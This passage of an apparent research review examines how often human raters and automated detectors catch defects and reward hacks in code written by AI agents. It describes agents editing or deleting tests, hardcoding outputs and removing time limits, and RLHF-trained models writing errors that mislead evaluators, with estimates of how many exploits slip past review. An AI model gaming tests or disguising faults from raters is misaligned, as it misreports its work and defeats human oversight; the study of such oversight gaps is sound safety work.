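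Of the review features the study also examined, the number of directories in the change was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers caught the defect. They were less likely to catch it as the number rose (odds ratio 0.76). The number of directories was closely correlated with the numbers of files and changed lines, so the researchers kept only the first of these three in their model. The result agrees with the advice to keep reviews small, but it can't show whether the length of a change or its spread across directories causes the misses.

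Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect if the change was meant to fix a bug, if the review stayed open longer, or if they had often reviewed the same author's work. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Reviewers who had taken part in more reviews were more likely to miss the defect. The records don't show why, but experienced reviewers may receive the most difficult changes, or people with many reviews may have less time for each one.

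### Defects that appear after release

Another way to judge reviews is to count the defects that users and developers report after release. McIntosh and colleagues reported that measures of reviewing were associated with these defects. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with the original data from Qt, a large open-source project, and extended it to Google's Chrome browser.

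Krutauz and colleagues found that the apparent effect of a review measure changed between releases and depended on which other measures they kept in the model. Models without any review measures explained post-release defects as well as models with them, or better. The number of earlier defects, the size of the component and facts about its authors had the strongest and most consistent associations with post-release defects. In discussion with the researchers, McIntosh agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional measures.

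Much of the instability came from measures that rise and fall together. Krutauz and colleagues separated them using a Bayesian network, a model of which measures depend on which others. They found no direct link between review measures and later defects. For example, changes approved without discussion were more common in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. In a simpler model, the lack of discussion might appear to cause defects that had more to do with the file's history.

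Their measure of speed also shows how little we can learn about reading from such records. They counted a review as rushed if it concluded faster than 200 lines an hour, the same threshold that Kemerer and Paulk used. But a review can stay open for days while the reviewer does other work, so a change that waited two days and was then read for one minute would not count as rushed. At Lucent, inspections took a median of 21 working days from request to finished repairs, although a typical 300-line unit needed only about seven person-hours of preparation and meetings.

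These results do not show that reviews fail to prevent defects. Chrome requires a review for every change, so the analysis compares more thorough reviews with less thorough ones and includes no unreviewed code. It also counts only defects that people reported after release, and a component may have few reports because its reviewers were careful, its developers were careful or it had very few users.

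## Tests of paid raters and annotators on model-written code

The reviewers in the company records read code by their own colleagues. Two studies from 2024 are closer to a rater's job, because the researchers paid people to judge code written by language models and already knew which code was wrong. Both measured recall, but only one gives it as a percentage. In later work on exploits, people mostly checked labels that software had proposed, so we can't tell from it how many exploits a rater would miss.

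### Contractors and planted bugs

OpenAI pays contractors to rate answers for training ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could help these raters find mistakes. The researchers trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to read a question and an answer containing code and comment on passages that looked wrong. For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code without help.

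The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4% of them. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. The answers in the training data averaged roughly 300 to 400 tokens (words or parts of words), or perhaps 30 to 50 lines. Even allowing for the time they spent writing comments, the contractors worked far more slowly than the 200 lines an hour in Kemerer and Paulk's analysis.

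The researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. They also had a model critic review the altered code three times, and were supposed to make sure it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for the research team to spot as well. Other contractors later read the reviews without knowing who or what had written them, and judged whether each one mentioned the inserted bug.

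This procedure measures recall. CriticGPT and a version of ChatGPT with no special training as a critic both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. They did so even though the selection rule favoured bugs that a model had missed, which should have lowered the models' scores more than the contractors'. McAleese and colleagues plot the contractors' rate in a chart but don't state it in the text, so the study gives no exact human percentage to compare with the 47% to 60% from the reading experiments. An exact figure would apply only to bugs that people had chosen for their difficulty.

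After reading some of the human reviews, the researchers gave three reasons for the shortfall, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the Python library in question, and some bugs were hard to see. Review length supports the first reason, since human reviews in the training data averaged 126 tokens and the model's averaged 310 in the same part of the data.

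The researchers found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and problems that did not exist. The contractors' short reviews contained far fewer of both, so some of the gap in recall could come from a stricter standard for what deserves a comment rather than from carelessness. The planted-bug test cannot show whether it did, because every answer in it contained a bug.

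Raters' lack of library knowledge should matter less for a test edit, since they don't need it to see that 2.5 has become a range. The code in this study was also structured much more simply than an agent's work. Each answer was a single block, with no other files to open and no test suite to alter.

### What a model's comments add

In another part of the study, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often kept or deleted comments but added new ones less often.

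Reviews that contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help missed fewer serious problems than reviews by contractors working alone. They also contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own reviews, but were not more comprehensive. The model evidently supplied most of the recall, and the contractors improved precision by deleting bad comments. A rater who works this way may be good at rejecting invented problems but will probably pass an exploit that the model did not mention.

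McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had already marked "flawless". Where it objected, they asked a person to re-examine the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Most of these tasks did not involve code. The two percentages may also describe different selections of answers, so their ratio would not be a recall rate. Still, they suggest that a second unaided rater finds only some of what the first one missed.

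Comments from an early critic model made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy in a test with difficult programming-competition problems. The contractors could not run any code and had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions, only one of which passed all the tests. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct solution to each problem, and the critic could not spot the errors in plausible but failing solutions.

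Automated reviewers now have access to more than a block of code. In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a reviewer trained as part of two GPT-5-generation coding models. Letting it search the whole repository and run code improved both its recall and its precision. OpenAI favours precision over recall when it deploys the reviewer, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. An organisation that gives its raters such a tool should therefore not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a change is sound.

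### Evaluators before and after the model's training

Raters' verdicts also influence the model outputs they read later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with an automatic stand-in for the people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to notice.

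Their programming experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, and competition-style problems with an average of 34 tests each. No large collection of human verdicts existed for such problems, so the researchers simulated them. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with real evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. People evaluated the model's programs only after this training.

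Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody told them whether a program came from the model before or after training, and no student saw the same problem twice.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
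| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Recall (wrong programs that evaluators rejected) | 70.4% | 52.1% |
| Incorrect verdicts on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

The first two rows cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the drop in recall is not explained by the model failing on different problems. The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs hardly changed.

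These recall figures look high compared with those from the reading experiments, but the task was easier in one respect. Evaluators only had to decide whether a program was wrong, whereas Basili and Selby's readers had to report the actual fault. Rejecting programs by coin toss would give a recall of 50%. Wen and colleagues also counted an evaluator who was exactly 50% confident as having rejected the program, which raises recall when an unsure evaluator judges a wrong program. After training, the evaluators' overall error rate was 45.7%, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

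Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model, so one or two easily misled people can't explain the result. The size of the loss in recall is still uncertain, though, because there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049. The experiment also used one small model from an earlier generation. It is good evidence that training can lower recall, but too limited to estimate reliably how much recall a present-day rater would lose.

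### Why recall fell although the evaluators tried harder

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not making less effort. The mix of errors had changed. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward a wrong program could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even when it failed more of the problem's official tests than the earlier model's program had.

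The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. Evaluators also tended to look first for lines that would obviously fail on an edge case, such as one that reads before the start of a list, and the trained model wrote fewer of those.

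An invented example shows how selection alone can do this. Suppose that a model writes 100 wrong programs, 50 with obvious errors and 50 with subtle ones, and that raters reject 90% of the obvious group and 30% of the subtle group. They reject 45 + 15 = 60 programs, so recall is 60%. The 40 that get through consist of 5 with obvious errors and 35 with subtle ones. If training rewards the model for these, and its later mistakes have the same proportions, the raters' recall will be:

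(5 × 90% + 35 × 30%) / 40 = 37.5%

The raters are exactly as skilled as before. As in Wagner's formula, recall has fallen because the average defect has become more difficult.

The same could happen with exploits. If raters reliably reject loosened assertions but accept well-disguised hardcoded outputs, their verdicts reward the model for disguising its exploits. This is an inference, because the programs in the experiment were wrong solutions and the model had no test files to edit. Raters in that experiment could also try their own inputs, which would expose a `median` function hardcoded for one list.

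Training does not have this effect when the reward is accurate. Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model on all the official tests, and its wrong programs misled evaluators far less often. *hacktrace* describes a detector that remained accurate while a coding model was trained against it. This detector reads the model's internal computations, which human raters cannot see. When the model was penalised each time the detector suspected an exploit, the share of exploits among passing solutions fell from 82–91% to 1–5%.

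Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detection method that had separated deliberately sabotaged programs from sound ones almost perfectly. On their own trained model's errors, it did little better than chance. People might also find planted defects easier to detect than defects that have survived training against human evaluators, in which case recall measured with planted exploits would overstate recall on the surviving defects.

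### Annotators who agree can miss the same exploits

Three engineers with at least two years of industry experience, paid $20 an hour, annotated the agent records that make up TRACE, the dataset in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, invented these records. It wrote 249 of the 517 records in the final set without exploits. For the rest, it was told which exploit to include and asked to let the exploit emerge gradually.

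The engineers accepted about 81% of the records they reviewed. This figure is not recall, because an engineer could reject a record for being unrealistic as well as for lacking the intended exploit. The researchers dropped the rejected records and those on which the annotators disagreed strongly. Software had also checked whether each exploit was detectable before the engineers saw the records. An exploit too subtle for people to notice therefore had little chance of reaching the final set.

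The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the researchers' table, kappa was 0.776 for whether a record contained an exploit and 0.82 for the type of exploit, though they quote the 0.82 beside the acceptance rate. Both values indicate that the engineers applied similar standards.

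Raters with similar standards can still have low recall. In the invented queue of 200 changes with 20 exploits, one rater found 12 exploits and missed 8. If a second rater gave the same verdicts, kappa would be 1 but recall would still be 60%. Calculating recall requires another source that identifies the 8 missed exploits. The researchers had such a source because they had told Claude Code what to include, but they do not report how often the engineers found the intended exploit without help.

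The engineers gave an average difficulty rating of 2.5, on a scale where 2 meant a few minutes of review and 3 meant about 15 minutes. A rater who allows two minutes for a long record would therefore have less time than these annotators typically needed.

The 97.0% from the human audit of *hacktrace* also measures agreement. That figure and the audit's kappa of 0.94 imply that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. The sample must therefore have contained roughly as many exploits as sound runs, a far higher share of exploits than some raters would see.

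### Checking only what software has flagged

In *EvilGenie*, three commercial coding agents attempted 154 hard competition problems in a folder where they could read and change the tests. The researchers held out some tests. Besides the edits to test files, a person reviewed solutions that failed only the held-out tests and solutions flagged by any of several language-model judges, 27 cases in all.

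As with the filter in *FrogNano*, such a review measures the precision of the warnings but not their recall. The researchers thought it unlikely that many exploits had escaped every detector, but they counted the unexamined solutions as sound, so they described their count of exploits as a lower bound.

The first screen of *hacktrace* missed about a quarter of the dataset's known exploits. A language model initially judged only some of the 173,561 records. A wider search then took in cases such as failed attempts, emptied test files and short passing solutions, and added 8,413 exploits, for a total of 34,273. People who only confirmed the original labels would not have found the missing exploits.

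No study published by October 2026 appears to have given people unflagged agent diffs, some containing known exploits, and reported what share of the exploits they caught. The charts for TRACE include a human score, and the text describes human performance as strong but gives no percentage. The only recall figures for people judging model-written code therefore concern ordinary errors.

### How automatic detectors handle hardcoded outputs

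Automatic detectors have more published results. In *EvilGenie*, the counts for two of the agents, Codex and Claude Code, allow a comparison between held-out tests and language-model judges. The tables add up to 11 confirmed exploits by these agents, all hardcoded outputs, although the paper gives 12 elsewhere.

| Detector | Hardcoded outputs flagged | Other solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 6 of 11 | 6 |
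| GPT-5 as judge | 9 of 11 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 9 of 11 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 5 of 11 | 2 |

The shares in the middle column probably overestimate recall, because the researchers knew about these 11 exploits only through the detectors. The sample is also small. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem whose test was faulty. The judge had not seen the test, so the code could look like an honest mistake.

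The detector based on held-out tests missed five exploits. Three contained hardcoded answers but failed some of the visible tests, and the detector only considered solutions that had passed those. The other two passed the held-out tests. Honest solutions sometimes failed a held-out test because they were too slow or overlooked an unusual case. A rater who receives only the results of held-out tests would make the same mistakes.

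Contest programs are probably an easy case. *EvilGenie* cites ImpossibleBench, another benchmark for exploits, in which model judges did substantially worse on repair tasks in real software projects than on contest problems.

### How they handle test edits

The judges in *EvilGenie* saw the problem and the agent's solution file but not the test files, so they could not have detected a test edit that left no trace in the solution. The check for changed test files caught the only confirmed test edit on the benchmark, in which Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script and removed its time limit. Held-out tests could not have revealed this edit, because the submitted solution was correct even under the original script.

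The same check flagged five or six cases (the paper gives both numbers) in which Gemini CLI deleted the test script after finishing a correct solution. The researchers considered this undesirable but did not count it as an exploit.

Gomez separated the evidence in a similar way, using one channel to detect answers the agent had copied from the test data into its solution and another to detect edits to the test files. The channels could therefore give different results for the same run. Gomez did not count reading the tests without changing them as an exploit.

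In the part of *hacktrace* where the agent could edit tests, 98.2% of the exploits included a change to the tests, so a simple file comparison would have flagged nearly all of them. More elaborate detectors sometimes did worse, depending on what they were trained to detect. Detectors trained only on successful exploits often gave failed attempts lower suspicion scores than honest runs on the same problem, because their training data labeled failed attempts as benign. Training them on both successful and failed attempts removed the problem.

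The models the TRACE researchers tested were also better at recognising manipulated tests than exploits that depend on the purpose of the task. The researchers' headline "Detection Rate" averages two scores, one for records with exploits and one for records without. Each score combines precision with recall, so the rate is not the same as recall. A detector that never flagged anything would score about 33% on the dataset's own mixture of records. GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

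The models missed some problems because the user in the record had accepted the agent's work, which the models often treated as proof that nothing was wrong. If developers use such a model to check the work of human raters, a rater's mistaken approval could make the model less likely to flag the mistake.

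## Records and surveys of how people review agents' pull requests

The contractors and students in the paid tests had to judge every program they accepted. On GitHub or inside a company, a reviewer can approve an agent's pull request without comment, leave it to an automated reviewer or never open it. Repository and company records show how often people do each, and surveys show what reviewers say they look for. Neither measures recall, because nobody counted the defects in the code under review.

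### How many agents' pull requests a person reviews

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analyses 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. For some of these projects, it also covers pull requests written by people. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
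|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Automated only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Human and automated | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Human only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Across all projects, only 15.9% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review involving a person. In the shared projects, however, the figure was 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's. The low overall figure therefore reflects differences between projects more than how reviewers treat agents. It may also be too low, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and silently approved it.

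In the shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Most of the other comments fell into a category that includes both detailed criticism and a bare "lgtm" (looks good to me), so a human comment is weak evidence that someone inspected the code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a collection of GitHub projects, the share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as the share for people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues found no recorded human review for 69% of people's pull requests, but they studied different projects, included pull requests that were never merged, and counted silent approvals as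 no review.

Even within one dataset, a comparison of how often agents' and people's pull requests receive independent review can depend on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Agents' pull requests receive independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

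### Reviewers approve more as they gain experience

Habituation means responding less to something after encountering it many times. A reviewer who has approved many agent changes without trouble might start to read them less carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of this in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during about seven months of 2025. The reviews came from AIDev, the collection of agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues also used.

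A review could end in an approval, a request for changes or comments without a verdict. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The trend looks steeper between the first and last tenths, where approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

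The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time when nobody was reading it. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time on each change, though their data don't include reading time.

They consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation. The size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so easier changes are an unlikely cause. The approval rate for people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

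The rival explanation is that the agents improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Better agents would also explain why approvals rose only for agents' code.

Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.56), which Yu and colleagues interpret as a sign of less inspection. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less even when reading just as carefully, so the correlation doesn't favour either explanation.

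Their comparison of experience with calendar time is better evidence for habituation. Agent updates reach all reviewers at about the same time, yet approvals followed the number of agent changes a person had reviewed more closely than the date. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two reliably. The reviewer is also often the person who started the agent, so reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer tasks. The code would then improve with the reviewer's experience, and the date would matter less.

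### Which data would separate the explanations

Approvals and objections can't settle the matter. Suppose, for example, a reviewer reads 100 agent changes in each period, objects whenever they notice a fault, and never objects to a sound change.

| Period | Faulty changes | Recall | Objections | Approvals | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 50% | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Late, if the agent improved | 24 | 50% | 12 | 88 | 12 |
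| Late, if the reviewer habituated | 40 | 30% | 12 | 88 | 28 |

The reviewer leaves the same record in both late periods but approves more than twice as many faulty changes after habituation. To tell the two periods apart, researchers need a count of faulty changes that doesn't depend on the reviewer. They could write new held-out tests for a sample of early and late pull requests, run them on the submitted code, and check what share of the failing changes the reviewer had approved.

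Planted defects would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could prepare a set of faulty changes and randomly decide whether each reviewer sees a given change early or late. If reviewers approved more of the faulty changes they saw late, improvement in the agents could not be the reason. Recordings of which files reviewers opened, and for how long, would also show whether they had stopped looking at the tests.

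### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per active developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

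The company had 3.1 times as many total pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

The share of the company's pull requests covered by automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some silent approvals may have followed careful reading, but probably not all of them did, since each reviewer had twice as much to read.

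Reviewers did not review AI-written code less closely than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. After the mandate, the labeled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The decline in human review therefore seems to have affected the company's code generally, though the comparison is weaker for the last months, when few pull requests lacked the label.

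### What flat revert rates leave out

The company merged 91% of its pull requests before the mandate and 85% by the end, which He and colleagues describe as roughly flat. A merge rate can't show whether review still works, because careless reviewers merge almost everything. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after approval. Their share of all pull requests declined slightly. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but their new features rose by nearly as much, so the extra fixes may only reflect more work overall.

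How much a revert rate can show about missed defects depends on what happens after the merge:

share of changes reverted = prevalence × (1 − recall) × share of missed defects that lead to a revert

Suppose that 10% of changes contain a defect, reviewers catch half of them, and a fifth of the missed defects lead to a revert. Developers then revert 1% of all changes. If reviewers catch only 30% of defects and all else stays the same, the revert rate rises to 1.4%. But it stays at 1% if the share of changes with a defect also falls to about 7%, or if only one missed defect in seven now leads to a revert. Fewer missed defects could easily lead to reverts in a busy company where developers repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, or haven't yet noticed the fault.

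He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. This is reasonable, because a large increase in changes that broke the product would probably have led to more reverts. They also warn that reverts and follow-up fixes miss some defects, incidents and maintenance problems. These measures are especially likely to miss bad test edits. If an edit loosens an assertion and the product later fails in a way the old assertion would have caught, developers may revert the change that caused the failure and leave the loosened assertion in place.

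### What reviewers say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, with matching questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI. Almost half had reviewed more than 40 pull requests written mainly by AI.

| Answer | People's pull requests | AI's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
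| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Usually approves once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approves after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks approval if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

In a direct comparison, 61.1% of respondents said they require more evidence for AI pull requests than for human ones. They also said they inspect tests more often but are less willing to approve a change based on them. Some explained that generated tests can be shallow or miss the risky behaviour. These answers are relevant to exploits because a reviewer who inspects tests more often would have a reasonable chance of seeing a test edit, although the survey did not ask about weakened tests.

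In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. The participants appear to be the same 239 people, so this is not independent confirmation. For code reorganisation that should not alter behaviour, 52.3% said they were likely or very likely to accept a person's change, and 19.7% said the same of an AI's. For added tests, the figures were 79.5% and 61.5%. The effect of authorship may be smaller than these differences, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation.

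Most respondents would therefore still accept an agent's added tests without further explanation, so a new test that checks too little can more easily get through review. One respondent said they used to glance over added tests but now examine them closely, because generated tests may raise coverage and still miss important cases.

### How the surveys and records can both be right

Reviewers express suspicion in the surveys, but the records show rising approvals and fewer written comments. Part of this apparent conflict comes from comparing a level with a trend, since a person can trust AI less than they trust people and still trust it more than they did six months ago. In January 2025, reviewers in the data from Yu and colleagues approved agents' pull requests less often than people's, as the survey would suggest. By June, they approved agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more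 often.

The survey contains weak evidence of the same adjustment. Respondents who had reviewed more AI pull requests reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the correlation was only −0.13 and other tests of the relationship were not significant.

Workload can also prevent reviewers from doing what they intend. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI pull requests became common. A reviewer may examine some more closely and have no time left for others. This fits the company record, where AI-labelled changes drew slightly more comments while the share of pull requests with any human comment fell. A text in the collection that Agarwal and colleagues analysed describes engineers with 200 AI pull requests per work cycle as "skimming, not reading". Such accounts make the explanation plausible, but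 the collection over-represents vocal early adopters and includes promotion by companies that sell review tools.

Surveys can capture careful reading that appears in the records only as an approval, but respondents may describe the review they think they ought to do. Asking about human and AI code side by side also encourages them to report a difference, whereas in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, labels that named a human or an AI had no clear effect on decisions.

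The records deserve more weight than the surveys as evidence of how much review takes place, since they don't depend on self-reports. The surveys are more useful for deciding what to observe next, such as whether reviewers open the tests as often as they say.

### Maintainers, staff and paid raters

None of these studies followed paid raters, so applying their findings to raters requires some inference. Volunteer maintainers have limited time and decide for themselves what to read. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, which recruited many people through open-source projects, 64.9% said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI pull request with a vague description, and 51.0% said the same of very large ones. Maintainers usually know the project and may have to live with whatever they accept, so they have good reason to refuse doubtful code.

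Staff reviewers also tend to know the code, and they can question the colleague who submitted the change. However, they have to fit reviews around their own programming, and their employer's targets may favour approval. The company that He and colleagues studied had a target for the number of merged pull requests, so an engineer who held up a colleague's change to investigate a suspicious test also slowed progress towards the target.

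Paid raters have time set aside for judging and normally have to return a verdict on each change. The OpenAI contractors could decline tasks but seldom did. The large share of agents' pull requests that nobody reviews is therefore a poor guide to how many exploits raters would miss. Raters are less likely than pull request reviewers to know the project, and they may have nobody to ask why a test changed. They also don't have to maintain the code. Paying per task rewards fast verdicts, while a bonus for correct verdicts only works if someone else can check which were correct.

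Raters could become habituated faster because they may read only agent code. The 400 reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues averaged about 29 reviews of agents' pull requests over the whole study period. At the OpenAI contractors' pace of about 50 minutes per answer, a full-time rater would complete 29 reviews in about three days. A maintainer may eventually hear about a bug they approved, but a rater who misses an exploit will usually learn of it only if the organisation checks the work and tells them.

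## What the rates predict for test edits and hardcoded outputs

Nobody has measured what share of agents' exploits a rater reports, so any figure for test edits or hardcoded outputs has to be calculated from recall on other defects. The closest data come from an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. They asked the agent to write a function, and could read, edit and run the code before submitting it. In two tasks, the code passed the checks but failed on an edge case or broke a less obvious requirement. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

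Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They may have noticed slightly more defects than they repaired, because noticing a defect without fixing it counted as a failure. The repair rate was 17% among the six beginners and 57% among the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

| Study | Readers and defects | Share found |
|---|---|---|
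| Braz and colleagues | Reviewers without a security instruction, vulnerabilities | 12% |
| Spadini and colleagues | Reviewers shown production code first, bugs in tests | 17% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Users of a coding agent, defects that passed the checks | 39% |
| Spadini and colleagues | Reviewers shown tests first, bugs in tests | 40% |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Reviewers without a special instruction, two ordinary bugs | 48% |
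| Braz and colleagues | Reviewers with a security instruction, vulnerabilities | 54% |
| Basili and Selby | Professionals reading small programs | about 60% |
| Wen and colleagues | Evaluators of programs from a model before training | 70% |

Reasonable inputs for recall are 0.15 (low), 0.5 (middle) and 0.7 (high). The low value describes people who were not looking for the defect or may never have opened the file. The high value is generous, because those evaluators could run the program and only had to say that it was wrong. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) mentions an often-cited field result that 54% to 56% of reviews missed bugs. That figure doesn't fit the table because it is a share of reviews, while recall is a share of bugs.

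### A queue of 1,000 diffs

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 diffs (5%) contain an exploit and that the rater wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound ones. The calculated results are:

| Recall | Exploits caught | Sound diffs flagged | Precision | Exploits among approved diffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 95 | 7% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 95 | 21% | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 95 | 27% | 1.7% |

At the middle value, about four of every five flags are false alarms, and the exploit rate among approved diffs is still more than half the rate in the original queue. Even at the high value, the approved diffs contain 15 exploits.

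The false-alarm rate is the least supported input, because none of the reading experiments measured it on sound changes. It also strongly affects precision. If the rater wrongly flagged 2% of sound diffs instead of 10%, there would be 19 false alarms, and precision at the middle recall would rise from 21% to 57%.

Flagging every diff that touches a test file would catch all test edits, but it would also flag many sound diffs. Milanese, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, found tests in 42.9% of 6,582 pull requests that people produced with agents. If sound diffs in the queue contain tests equally often, the rule flags about 408 of them. Even if all 50 exploits are test edits, precision is only 11%.

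### Reasons to expect a different recall for exploits

These calculations assume that exploits are as easy to notice as the defects in the experiments. There are reasons to think they could be either easier or harder to notice. In the table, "measured" means that researchers observed the effect in people judging code, though never with exploits. "Inferred" means that the evidence comes from a different task or a related kind of defect.

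| Reason | Expected effect on recall | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The diff lists the changed test file | Higher | Untested |
| Stored answers look odd | Higher | Inferred from textbook vulnerabilities |
| The rater knows what to seek | Higher | Measured for vulnerabilities |
| Exploits are rare | Lower | Inferred from visual search and cancer screening |
| The diff is long | Lower | Measured for ordinary defects |
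| The special case is disguised | Lower | Untested |
| The tests pass | Lower | Measured for an agent's defects |
| Training favours what raters miss | Lower | Measured for wrong programs |

The list of changed files helps the rater only if changed tests are unusual. Agents tend to add new tests, as Milanese and colleagues also found, so an altered assertion in an old test is a better warning than a test file in the list. However, the rater has to open the file to see the altered assertion.

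Little legitimate code looks like a hardcoded output, so a rater who knows about hardcoding might recognise it as readily as reviewers recognised the textbook database attack.

Participants in the agent experiment readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but missed most of the defects that the checks did not expose. A comment with each failed check also pointed out the problem, so this contrast overstates the effect of the test result alone. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect that the checks had not exposed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't rely on rechecking only the verdicts that raters were unsure about to find missed exploits.

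Developers express caution about agents' code that has passed its tests, and Rahman and colleagues found no sign that this caution depended on reviewing experience. However, caution raises recall only if it leads the rater to try an input on which the code fails.

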